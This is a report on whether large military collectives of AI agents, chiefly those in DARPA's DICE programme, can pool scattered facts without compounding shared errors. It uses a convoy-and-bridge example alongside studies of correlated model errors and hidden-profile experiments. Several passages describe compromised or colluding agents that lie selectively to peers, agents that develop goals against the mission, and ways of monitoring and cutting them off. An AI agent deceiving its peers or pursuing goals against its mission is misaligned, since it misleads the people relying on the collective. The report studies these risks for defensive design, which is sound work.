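# Can large groups of AI agents pool military information without reinforcing their errors?

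## The claim, the programmes behind it and the basic ideas

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that takes in information, reasons about it, exchanges messages and acts towards a goal. One agent might monitor a drone's camera and report what appears, while another tracks fuel stocks and orders more. Developers often combine several agents into a team so that members with different tools and data can divide a job. Armed forces have begun to fund research into far larger teams, in which thousands of agents would each have a partial view of a battlefield and together work out what is happening and how to respond.

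The most detailed public statement of this ambition is *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), a call for research proposals from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds advanced research for the US military. DARPA expects exchanges among agents to produce capabilities that reach "beyond the intelligence of individual agents". Put as a testable claim, this means that a large group of agents can combine what its members have learned into a better judgement than any one of them would reach, even though some members are wrong, some have been deceived and a few may be working for the enemy.

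A message is anything one agent sends another, such as a report, a question or an offer to take on a task. Agents that exchange messages and work on one mission form a collective. Most collectives today depend on an orchestrator, a central program or agent that assigns tasks to the others and combines their results. A decentralised collective has no fixed orchestrator, so the group's beliefs can only come from the messages its members send each other.

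### Two bridges

Suppose, for example, that a supply convoy has to cross a river before dawn, and a collective of agents has to recommend either the north bridge or the south bridge. Every agent starts out knowing that the northern road is an hour shorter and that last week's satellite picture shows the north bridge standing. Each agent's only other information comes from its own job.

- An agent that reads engineers' reports has learned that a flood cracked a pier of the north bridge, which can now carry no more than 20 tonnes.
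- An agent with the loading list has the weights of the vehicles. Half of them are fuel tankers of 30 tonnes.
- An agent with a drone camera has picked up a column of unidentified vehicles near the south bridge at dusk.
- An agent with local records has evidence that farm lorries cross the south bridge every evening during the harvest.

Facts like these, which only one agent or a few hold at the start, are private information. Together they point to the south bridge, but none of the four agents could work that out alone. The weight limit looks harmless without the loading list, and the vehicles at dusk look like an ambush without the harvest records. If each agent votes using only its own information, all four wrongly choose north, even though the group has the information it needs to choose correctly. The engineers' report describes a bridge that is open with a restriction, the loading list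 and the harvest records give no reason to avoid the shorter road, and the drone footage gives a reason to stay away from the south.

With four agents, an easy remedy is to send everything to an orchestrator and let it decide. This gets harder when thousands of agents have their own reports, when radio links fail, or when the enemy targets the orchestrator.

### Moving together and judging together

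The word "swarm" covers two different problems. A drone swarm coordinates movement. Each drone keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their speed and heading, and closes the gap when one falls. According to TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones*, a true military swarm needs every drone to share information, adapt to losses and take part in decisions, with no single point of failure, and is not yet dependable in battle. The drone light shows that people often cite as proof fly pre-programmed routes under central control.

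When drones settle on a common heading, though, many headings will work as long as all the drones fly the same one. Success depends mostly on agreement, and a drone that gets the heading wrong soon comes too close to its neighbours or loses them. But whether the north bridge can carry 30 tonnes does not depend on what the agents believe. If they agree to use it and are wrong, they get no warning until the first tanker drives onto it. A method that brings a group to agreement quickly may therefore work very well for coordinating flight but make the group's factual judgements worse.

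In practice, a swarm that searches for a target faces both problems, because its members have to coordinate their movement and also pool their beliefs to decide what they have found.

### What DARPA proposes

DICE is mainly about judging and planning. DARPA begins with the way developers build groups of agents now: they assemble them ad hoc and run them through a central planner, a router or a hand-written workflow. The agency calls central orchestration the dominant weakness of these systems. Its argument has several parts:

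- If the orchestrator fails, everything fails with it.
- All that the other agents find has to fit into what one model can take in at once, and models handle very long inputs poorly, so the orchestrator limits how far the group can grow.
- When the situation changes, the news has to travel to the centre, a new plan has to take shape there, and the plan then has to travel out again.
- An orchestrator under enemy control can spread errors to every member.

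DARPA adds two complaints that are more about the models than about how they are organised. Language models tend to invent missing information when they should wait or ask, and they drift from their original role over long exchanges. Removing the orchestrator fixes neither problem. An agent that guesses the weight of a tanker will guess just as readily in a decentralised collective, and its peers may then pass the guess on. The programme accounts for this by devoting half of its research to controlling single agents. DARPA also expects orchestrated systems to do better on some jobs with well-defined workflows, and how far its case for decentralisation holds against a well-built orchestrator is disputed.

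DICE would replace the orchestrator with a local adaptor for each agent. This software would coordinate with other agents' adaptors and keep its own agent to its role and the mission. If the agent uses an open-weight model, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, the adaptor could adjust the model's internal activity as it reasons. With a closed model, the adaptor can only manage what surrounds the model, such as its memory and the text it receives. The same research teams must build both the part that coordinates with other adaptors and the part that keeps the agent to its role and mission, while a separate team supplies the agents, the simulated world and the tests.

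DARPA describes an auction as an example of coordination without a centre. A user gives the mission to whichever agents are within reach, and they pass it along. An agent that receives the mission can forward it unchanged, bid for the part it can do and broadcast the rest, or offer to do all of it. If an agent drops out, the others auction its task again without changing the rest of the plan. A fixed centre is banned, but agents may elect a temporary leader, provided that the arrangement adapts quickly and survives disruption.

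An auction of this kind assigns tasks to agents but does not determine which bridge is sound. The agent that wins the task of choosing a route may still choose using only a fraction of the facts. The programme covers this problem under a separate research question, called distributed context fusion. DARPA asks how agents should combine information that is incomplete, conflicting, delayed or deceptive, and how they can act safely if they never fully agree.

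It also says the test missions should probe whether agents can gather and integrate ambiguous or contradictory evidence "rather than amplifying shared priors". Of its demands on the missions, this is the closest to the subject of pooled judgement. A prior is what an agent believes before new evidence comes in. In the convoy's case, the shared prior is that the north bridge stands and the northern road is quicker. The agents would amplify it if each round of messages made them surer of this while they stopped mentioning the engineers' report about the pier.

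### Scale, messages and simulation

The programme is to last 36 months in three phases, with the following sizes and aims in DARPA's plan.

| Phase | Length | Main aim | Agents | Messages in a mission | Messages per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | Decentralisation, in comparison with an orchestrated system | 500 | 5,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 months | Robustness against adversaries | 5,000 | 50,000 | 10 |
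| 3 | 12 months | Growth in scale | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 |

DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)*, a companion document for bidders, confirms that the formal tests will run at these numbers of agents. It also explains that the message totals cover everything all agents send during a whole mission.

Ten messages per agent is far too few for every agent to tell every other agent one thing. At one recipient per message, that would take 249,500 messages for 500 agents and about 10 billion for 100,000. The planned totals are roughly 2 per cent of that in Phase 1 and 0.01 per cent in Phase 3. DARPA uses these totals to describe how complex a mission is and calls its measures notional, so they shouldn't be read as a strict quota. At these totals, an average agent in the full-size collective would hear directly from at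 most ten others. The report about the cracked pier would reach the agents that need it only if others passed it on, probably in shortened form or merged with something else.

A separate target limits how fast the number of messages needed to replan after a disturbance, such as the loss of a member, may grow with the size of the collective. For *n* agents, the number may grow in proportion to *n*² in Phase 1, *n* log *n* in Phase 2 and ideally only *n* in Phase 3. Doubling the size of a collective could therefore quadruple the messages needed under the Phase 1 limit, but only double them under the Phase 3 limit. The Phase 1 limit is generous, since 500² is 250,000, or fifty times the traffic planned for an entire Phase 1 mission, though a growth rate does not determine the actual number of messages.

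DARPA told bidders that the agents will not all be able to communicate and will not know every other agent's capabilities. It ruled out methods that rely on a central, up-to-date map of which agents are connected. A human user assigns the mission, and the collective then carries it out without continuous human intervention.

All the tests take place in simulation. DARPA excludes tests on physical platforms and will not pay for robots. The simulation need not have realistic physics, and a rule of probability may decide the outcome of a fight. One example in the DARPA solicitation is the planning of a whole conflict, from raw materials and factories through supply networks to battle and the assessment of damage afterwards. A convoy that has to choose a bridge would fit into such a simulation. Testers will tell some agents to misbehave, and these will serve as the compromised agents. Attacks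 on the communication network itself lie outside the programme's focus. A good result would therefore be evidence about reasoning and messages in a coarse model of war, against misconduct that the testers thought of in advance. It would leave open how jammed radios and a real opponent would change the result.

DICE is still a plan for research and has no results. DARPA posted the solicitation on 10 June 2026 and took proposals until 25 August. It does not appear to have announced any awards since, and it told bidders that it would not release funding details. Bidders had to budget for a start on 1 February 2027. If that date holds, the first contest with an orchestrated system would fall in September 2027 and the last, at the scale of 100,000 agents, in December 2029.

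### Other military programmes

Several other projects also use the vocabulary of agents and swarms, but most of them give the group a different task. The US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, set up seven "pace-setting projects" in its January AI strategy. Agent Network, the project closest to this report's question, is meant to develop agents for battle management and decision support. The department launched it on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The agents do not select or strike targets themselves.

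Agent Network does concern judgement, because it condenses many sources into a few options. Its design differs from that of DICE in that one of its two named contractors, Lumbra, works on orchestration technology, and a human commander makes the final judgement. The Department of War promises rigorous testing but does not describe how the agents would check one another's reports. A defence intelligence security official from outside the project told Washington Technology (*Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026) that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge, as offices across the department begin to deploy their own agents.

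The Department of War defines Swarm Forge, another of the seven projects, as a competitive mechanism in which elite military units and technology companies find, test and scale up new ways of fighting with and against AI. The project has less to do with swarms than its name suggests, and its definition does not require agents to pool what they know, although a particular experiment might.

The $100 million drone-swarm competition is about movement and command. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group opened it in January. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes a six-month contest in five phases for software that turns spoken orders into digital instructions and coordinates drones in the air and at sea. Pooled judgement is involved,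 at most, in the later phases, which include finding and eventually engaging targets. Even in those phases, some defence officials told Bloomberg, according to The Decoder, generative AI should translate commands and not control the drones' behaviour.

Chinese work on military swarms also has a long public record, and its best-known demonstration was of coordinated movement. In June 2017 the news agency Xinhua reported that the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group had flown 119 fixed-wing drones together in formation. Such a flight shows a lot about launch, spacing and radio links, but very little about whether the drones could resolve a disagreement about a fact.

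The organisations behind the American projects are still changing. In December 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. Of these efforts, only DICE explicitly aims to have a decentralised group form a sound common judgement from conflicting evidence.

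### Four abilities

A collective needs four abilities to recommend the right bridge under the conditions DARPA describes, and it can have some without the others.

The group has to combine fragments of information. One agent must consider the weight limit and the loading list together, although the two agents that hold these facts have no reason to think their own is important. Each agent has only about ten messages, so the group cannot rely on everyone sharing everything.

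The collective must also avoid shared errors, which many agents make together because they have the same model, data, sensor or source. If a thousand agents interpret last week's satellite picture with the same model, and it mistakes a shadow on the water for an intact bridge span, their thousand reports are worth no more than one. DICE calls for agents built on different models, and DARPA expects to use older versions of closed models partly to provide that variety. The DARPA solicitation also cites a hypothesis that capable models come to represent common concepts in very similar ways, which would make it easier to transfer control methods between models. If the hypothesis is right, this similarity could also lead different models to make the same mistakes. The wider policy may add to the problem, since the Department of War wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their public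 release, and such a rule tends to put the same few models everywhere.

An enemy might also deceive the collective from outside by planting a forged report, for example that the south bridge is mined. A loyal agent might pass it on in good faith. Checking the agent would reveal no fault, so the collective has to weigh the report's content and origin against its other information.

Finally, a collective has to isolate compromised members. The agent that reads the engineers' reports could be under enemy control and tell some peers that the pier is cracked and others that it is sound. DARPA also considers compromised agents that work together, and agents that develop goals conflicting with the mission without any enemy involvement. It wants the collective to track its members' reputations without a central authority and cut off those that fail. DARPA leaves it to the bidders to say how many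 compromised agents a collective can tolerate.

These demands can conflict. In the convoy's collective, one agent reports the cracked pier while many others report a standing bridge. A rule that discounts reports contradicting the majority would protect the group from a lone liar, but it would also discard the one report that keeps the tankers from falling into the river.

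## Why numbers help only when errors differ

The hope behind a very large collective is that many fallible judges can be more reliable together than any of them is alone. The French mathematician Condorcet gave this idea a precise form in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every voter has the same chance *p*, greater than one half, of choosing correctly. The voters' errors are independent, so one voter's error does not change the chance that another is wrong. Under these conditions, the majority in a group of three or more (an odd number, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

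Suppose each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three are right (0.6³, or 21.6 per cent) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent), for a total of 64.8 per cent. With 11 voters the figure is about 75 per cent, and with 101 it is about 98 per cent. Each voter is still wrong 40 per cent of the time, but in a large group more than half are rarely wrong at once. Out of 101 voters, about 61 will be right on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer are right, which is more than two standard deviations below the average.

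If *p* is below one half, the theorem works in reverse, and adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A majority of 101 voters who are each right 40 per cent of the time is right only 2 per cent of the time. The convoy's four agents are in this position, because each one's own information favours the north bridge, which is the wrong choice.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Imagine that 101 agents judge the north bridge from the same satellite picture, and that such pictures mislead one time in five. With a good picture each agent is right 70 per cent of the time, and with a misleading one only 20 per cent of the time. Each agent is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. But the majority is now right only 80 per cent of the time, because it is almost always right with a good picture and almost always wrong with a bad one. Increasing the number of agents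 to 100,000 would leave that figure at 80 per cent.

### The effective number

The effect of shared errors is easiest to calculate when the agents' estimates are averaged. Suppose *n* agents each estimate how many tonnes the north bridge can carry. Each estimate is the true figure plus an error. The errors average zero over many such questions, and all have the same variance σ², which is the average squared error. Any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

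The group's estimate is the average of the *n* individual ones, so its error is the sum of the *n* errors divided by *n*. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus a term for every ordered pair of agents. There are *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) pairs, each of which contributes ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

With independent errors ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/*n*, which shrinks towards nothing as the group grows. With correlated errors it shrinks only to ρσ². The effective number is the number of independent judgements whose average would be just as accurate. Setting σ² divided by that number equal to the variance above gives

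effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

However large *n* becomes, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ. If each agent is typically off by 5 tonnes, the average of 100 independent agents would typically be off by about half a tonne. At a correlation of 0.25, it would be off by about 2.5 tonnes, slightly worse than the average of four independent agents. The formula also leaves out constant bias. If every agent overestimates every bridge's limit by 3 tonnes, the average will be 3 tonnes too high at any group size.

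This formula is for averages, so for majority votes the effective number it gives is only a rough guide to how much independent judgement a group contains. In the satellite example, the correlation between two agents' errors is one sixth, so the formula makes the 101 agents equivalent to about 6 independent ones. Yet it would take 17 independent voters to match their majority's 80 per cent accuracy. A different pattern of errors can also have the same correlation but produce a more accurate majority. Suppose the agents normally judge independently, but one time in six a fault makes all of them repeat a single agent's answer. Each agent is still right 60 per cent of the time and the correlation is still one sixth, but the majority is now right about 92 per cent of the time.

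### How similar are the errors of real models?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed models' answers on two public leaderboards. One from the model-sharing site Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford University's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer. Under this measure, two good models don't count as alike merely because both are usually right.

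On HELM each question has three wrong options, so random errors would coincide a third of the time. The models' errors coincided 60 per cent of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which puts chance at about 13 per cent, and there the figure was 42 per cent. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both missed. (These are rates of agreement and not correlations, so they can't go into the formula for the effective number.)

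The same researchers found that when they used one model to mark other models' answers, it overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. An agent that checks its peers' reports would have the same weakness. They also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, every firm would have rejected about 0.3 per cent of applicants. In the simulation it was about 20 per cent, although some of those people may have been unsuited to the job.

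Forecasts allow a direct estimate of ρ. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, models from three different companies, 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions had already been settled between 2019 and 2025. Each model saw the question with some background and gave one probability. Its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between the errors of each pair of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. By the formula above, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro puts it at 1.3). Earlier research cited in the paper found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

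Many of the questions were older than the models, so the training data may have included some of the answers. Spiro flagged the 154 questions that all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence. Without them, the mean correlation was 0.78, so this kind of leakage does not explain the result. The check would miss questions whose answers only one model had learned in training, but those would tend to make the models' errors look less alike. A cleaner test would use questions that nobody can answer yet.

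More importantly, the design counts unpredictable outcomes as shared errors. Forecasters who all give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads will all miss by the same amount in the same direction, however different they are. Part of the 0.77 must come from such surprises, which would correlate the errors of any group of forecasters. But some of the models' error was avoidable. The Metaculus crowd had a mean squared error of 0.084 on these questions, against 0.161 for the best of the three models, although its members could follow the news and the models could not.

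*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a collective. In a prediction market, traders buy shares in the answer they believe. Purchases push up that answer's price, which serves as the group's estimate of its probability. Ten agents, all running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, traded on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Every agent started with $100, saw the current price before it traded, and bet only if it was more confident than the price implied. Winnings carried over to later questions, so accurate agents gained influence.

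The correlation between the agents' errors was 0.70, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The agents tended to be right or wrong together. The market picked the correct answer 67.6 per cent of the time (plus or minus about 5 points), compared with 70.2 per cent for an agent working alone. Adding agents did not improve the group's accuracy, which stayed between 66 and 70 per cent with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents. This result is valuable because it does not rest on the formula.

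They also ran models from four families separately (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM) and compared their errors. The average correlation was 0.68 between two runs of the same model and 0.396 between runs of two different models. With a correlation of 0.396, ten agents are worth about 2.2 independent forecasters, though this number was calculated with the formula rather than measured in a market with ten different models. The models were also small and the questions were chosen to trick people, so the exact correlations may not hold for stronger models on military questions.

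### The baseline problem

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that nobody can say models agree too much without first specifying how much independent models would agree. Monoculture here means that many decisions depend on one model or on very similar ones. The paper reanalyses the same two leaderboards as the 2025 leaderboard study, which Nikhil Garg also worked on.

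The objection is easiest to see with two imaginary, unconnected agents. Half of their questions are easy, and each agent gets 90 per cent of those right. The other half are hard, and each gets 30 per cent of those right, so each is right 60 per cent of the time overall. Someone who knew only that overall figure would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 52 per cent of questions. They will actually be both right or both wrong on 70 per cent, and their errors will have a correlation of 0.375. That is close to the figure for different models in the prediction-market study, but here it comes entirely from some questions being harder than others.

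Jo and colleagues allowed for this with a statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct response depends on the respondent's ability and the item's difficulty. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so difficulty also included how tempting a particular wrong answer was. Much of the excess agreement then disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

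But the paper also proves that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, even agreement that comes from a shared blind spot. The result also depends on which models are used to estimate difficulty. When the researchers used OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed unrelated to one another, but the correlation returned as the researchers added other companies' models. If a group of near-identical models all miss a question, their answers don't show whether the question was hard or the models shared a blind spot.

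The finding that holds up best after the adjustment is that the Hugging Face models fall into two clusters. These match who built the models and how, not whether a model is better at mathematics or reading. Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some real monoculture among these models. They leave the question open for HELM, because its models may be too similar to provide a fair standard of difficulty. Comparisons between pairs on the same questions are also more reliable than any single level of agreement. In the prediction-market study, which gave both kinds of pair the same questions, different models had less correlated errors than two runs of one model.

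The harm to a collective does not depend on the explanation. By majority vote, a large group of the imaginary agents would get nearly every easy question right and nearly every hard one wrong, so it would score about 50 per cent, worse than any of its members. The explanation does affect the remedy. If every model gets a question wrong because the evidence is poor, adding another model will not help, and the group needs better evidence. If one family of models has a blind spot, an agent from outside that family may catch the mistake.

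### Where shared errors come from

Large language models learn from much the same public text, so they can pick up the same misconceptions. Spiro found some evidence that these misconceptions began with people. The three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, most of all on questions about technology. Human forecasters had overestimated by almost exactly the same amount on technology questions before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Across five topics, the models' biases and the forecasters' biases had a correlation of 0.87, which is only suggestive with so few topics.

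Later training can narrow a model's answers further. In preference tuning, developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the one judges preferred. Begin and colleagues measured the effect on Tulu 3, a family of models whose developer published versions from before and after this step. The error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 among copies of the 8-billion-parameter version, and from 0.47 to 0.75 among copies of the 70-billion-parameter version, whose accuracy also rose from 68 to 78 per cent. The correlation rose more for a pair of models from Princeton, from 0.18 to 0.64, but before tuning that model was barely more accurate than a coin toss, and near-random answers have little correlation to begin with.

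All these comparisons are between copies of the same model. They are good evidence that preference tuning makes a model repeat the same mistakes more consistently, but they do not establish that it makes different companies' models make similar mistakes. Spiro suggests that it may, since companies reward similar kinds of helpfulness, though neither study tested this.

In a military collective, agents running different models may still make the same error because they receive the same wrong information. Ten different models can competently read the same misleading satellite picture and all wrongly report that a bridge is standing. Agents with separate cameras may still depend on the same positioning signal or out-of-date map. An enemy can also cause shared errors by deceiving many sensors at once.

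Another possible cause of shared errors is that models represent information in similar ways, which exposes a tension in DICE. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), a growing body of research has found that different models can develop similar internal representations even when their training data differ, and a few studies suggest that the similarity increases as models become more capable. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that this similarity is not a coincidence and called the idea the Platonic representation hypothesis.

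DARPA cites such similarity because it would make control methods easier to transfer between models. The Debrief's *DARPA Wants to Build an Army of 100,000 AI Agents* describes one method the programme is considering. Assigning a role to a model may produce a recognisable pattern in its internal activity, which DARPA calls a "role vector". Software could use that pattern to steer the model back when it starts to drift.

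Kim and colleagues point to research on similar representations as a possible explanation for the shared errors they found. However, two models could represent a bridge and a tanker in much the same way but have learned different facts about them, and none of the four error studies compared the models' internal activity. DARPA's test team could look for the connection directly by checking whether the models that are easiest to control with the same methods also make the same mistakes.

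### Mixing models

The obvious remedy, and the one DARPA has chosen, is to build the collective from different models. The evidence suggests that this helps only partly. In the prediction-market study, it lowered the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40, which leaves a good deal of shared error.

A real collective would also contain many copies of each model. If thousands of agents are spread evenly over four families, a quarter of all pairs run on the same model. The average correlation over all pairs is then about 0.47, based on the correlations that Begin and colleagues measured. The effective number therefore cannot exceed 2.1, however many agents there are. With ten families, the limit would be about 2.4 if the new families were no more alike than the first four.

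Begin and colleagues also tried two ways to vary agents that run on a single model. Giving them different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2 per cent, compared with 70.4 per cent for identical agents, but the margins of error overlap. Varying how random their answers were gave a similar correlation of 0.45, but accuracy fell to 66 per cent. Assigning roles takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying even when no second model is available, although it cannot supply facts that the model lacks.

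Adding a weaker model for variety can make a group's estimates less accurate. For example, a group might average, with equal weight, the estimates of the best available model and another whose typical error is 30 per cent larger. If their errors have a correlation of 0.396, the average has an error variance 7 per cent lower than the best model's. If the correlation is 0.77, as among the forecasters, the variance is 17 per cent higher, and the group would do better to ignore the second model or give it much less weight.

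Another difficulty is that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that two models shared more errors if they had the same developer or basic architecture, but also if both were accurate. On HELM, they estimate that agreement on errors between two models from different companies rises from about 60 per cent when both have average accuracy to about 74 per cent when both are one standard deviation above average. In their hiring simulation, firms still did best when they used the latest model from each company. Those models shared more errors than a random selection would, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

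DARPA plans to use older versions of closed models, which may introduce different errors but may also introduce more of them. Two generations from one company probably share training data and methods, so ten versions could provide far fewer than ten independent judgements. It would be better to choose the mixture by measuring which models fail together on questions like those in the mission.

### From ten agents to 100,000

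The table below uses the formula to calculate the effective number for a group of ten and for the three sizes that DARPA has set for its DICE tests. The correlation of 0.2 is the middle of the range that Spiro cites for human forecasters, and the other two correlations come from Begin and colleagues.

| Agents | Effective number at 0.2 (human forecasters) | Effective number at 0.396 (different models) | Effective number at 0.696 (copies of one model) |
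|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 5,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

At a correlation of 0.396, 100,000 agents are equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones. The first ten provide nearly all of the benefit, and the other 99,990 together add about a third of one independent agent. Lowering the correlation helps far more than adding agents. For 100,000 agents to be equivalent to 100 independent ones, the correlation would have to fall to about 0.01, far below any in these studies.

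This is a calculation, since nobody has measured the errors of 100,000 agents on one question. It assumes only that the average correlation between pairs of agents' errors stays about the same as the group grows. That correlation could fall if the new agents were truly different, and it would rise if they were mostly copies.

### Agents that know different things

In all of these measurements, the agents judged the same evidence. The models on the leaderboards saw identical questions, the forecasters read identical background texts, and the traders differed only in the prices they saw. A collective in the field is useful largely because its members see different things, and the limit of 2.5 does not apply to their combined knowledge.

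One agent with the loading list can change the answer about the convoy, even though a thousand more readers of the satellite picture could not. Its report adds new information rather than another attempt at the same estimate, so it makes no sense to average it with the rest. The effective number measures how much repeated judgements of one question are worth. It doesn't measure the value of a missing fact, which depends on how much the fact changes the decision.

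Separate observations can also make errors less alike when agents are estimating the same thing. Part of an agent's error comes from its model and part from what it observed. When all the agents study one picture, they largely share both parts. If engineers measure the bridge's cracked pier from several sides and each agent reads a different measurement, the part from observation varies between agents and the correlation falls. The correlation of 0.396 therefore depends on the evidence and the question as well as on the models.

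Shared error can still do damage when every agent holds a different fact, and sometimes it does more. Suppose the northern road has 100 stretches, a different agent reports the driving time for each, and the convoy's planner adds up the reports. Together the agents know far more than any one of them, and the planner needs every report to cover the whole route. If each report is typically off by a minute and the errors are independent, most of them cancel and the total will be off by about 10 minutes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.396, perhaps because all the agents underestimate how slowly tankers move on wet roads, the total will be off by more than an hour, because the shared error grows with the number of reports.

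A large group is therefore most likely to beat a small one when its agents hold private information, but counting votes does not reveal that information. The convoy's four agents would choose the wrong bridge even if their models had nothing in common, unless they exchanged the reasons for their votes.

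## Bringing scattered facts together in discussion

Four agents that explain their votes to one another should, in principle, find the right bridge, but groups of people in the same position often fail. Psychologists have studied why for forty years. Their standard test is the hidden profile, a decision in which the facts everyone holds point to a wrong option and the group can identify the right one only by pooling the facts its members hold privately.

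The test goes back to Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They had groups of four students choose one of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best by design, with eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while each rival had four good, four bad and eight neutral. In some groups every member read everything. In others the researchers split A's good points among the members, two each, but showed everyone all his bad ones. In one version everyone also saw all of B's good points, but each member saw only one of the bad. Together the four members still had the complete descriptions, and a full exchange would have put A ahead.

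According to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, groups whose members all read everything chose candidate A 83 per cent of the time. Groups with divided information tended to choose whichever candidate most members had preferred when they arrived. Stasser and Titus also tested members' memories before and after the discussion, and found that talking tended to preserve their distorted views of the candidates.

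They explain this with two biases. The first is that a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it, because more people could mention it. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 30 per cent chance of raising a fact they know. A fact known to all four then comes up 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact known to one member comes up 30 per cent of the time. If the right answer depends on two facts, each known only to a different member, both come up 9 per cent of the time. The second bias is that people argue for the option they already favour, so they bring up the facts that support it and leave out the rest.

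Later experiments support the importance of unshared facts. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that groups of three spent more of their discussion on shared facts, but that only the amount of discussion of unshared facts affected the quality of their decisions. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for finding the best option, but their groups still found it less often than they would have by guessing. Their analysis pointed to the limits of what members could remember. Those limits should matter less for AI agents, since each one can have its facts in front of it as text.

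### The convoy's two discussions

The choice of bridge is a hidden profile with two shared facts and four private ones.

| Fact | Who holds it | What it suggests on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The northern road is an hour shorter | Every agent | Go north |
| Last week's satellite picture shows the north bridge standing | Every agent | Go north |
| The north bridge can carry no more than 20 tonnes | Agent with the engineers' reports | The bridge is open, with a restriction |
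| Half the vehicles are tankers of 30 tonnes | Agent with the loading list | Nothing about the route |
| Unidentified vehicles were near the south bridge at dusk | Agent with the drone camera | Avoid the south |
| Farm lorries cross the south bridge every evening during the harvest | Agent with local records | No reason to give up the shorter road |

Suppose the agents speak in turn and may recommend a route straight away. The agent with the drone camera speaks first and recommends the north bridge, because the road is shorter and there were unidentified vehicles near the south bridge. The agent with the loading list agrees and adds that the satellite picture shows the north bridge standing. It leaves out the weights of the convoy's vehicles because nobody has mentioned a limit. The agent with local records could explain the vehicles seen at dusk, but the group is no longer considering the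 south bridge, so it repeats that the northern road saves an hour. The agent with the engineers' reports confirms that the north bridge is open. All four vote for the north bridge after hearing twice that its road is shorter, but without hearing about the 20-tonne limit.

Now suppose no agent may recommend a route until all four have reported what they found in their own jobs. The engineers' agent reports the north bridge's limit of 20 tonnes. The agent with the loading list reports tankers of 30 tonnes, so any of the four can now work out that the north bridge cannot carry them. The drone agent reports the vehicles near the south bridge, and the records agent replies that farm lorries cross there every evening at this time of year. The group chooses the south bridge. This discussion took four messages, the same number as the one that went wrong.

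### How language models do on the test

Groups of language-model agents mostly behave like the group that went wrong. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built HiddenBench, a test made up of 65 hidden profiles, and ran it on 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. They wrote three of the tasks themselves, adapted five from experiments on people and selected the other 57 from 200 candidates generated by GPT-4.1. They kept the candidates that GPT-4.1 agents could solve at least 80 per cent of the time with all the facts, and at most 20 per cent of the time with divided facts and no discussion.

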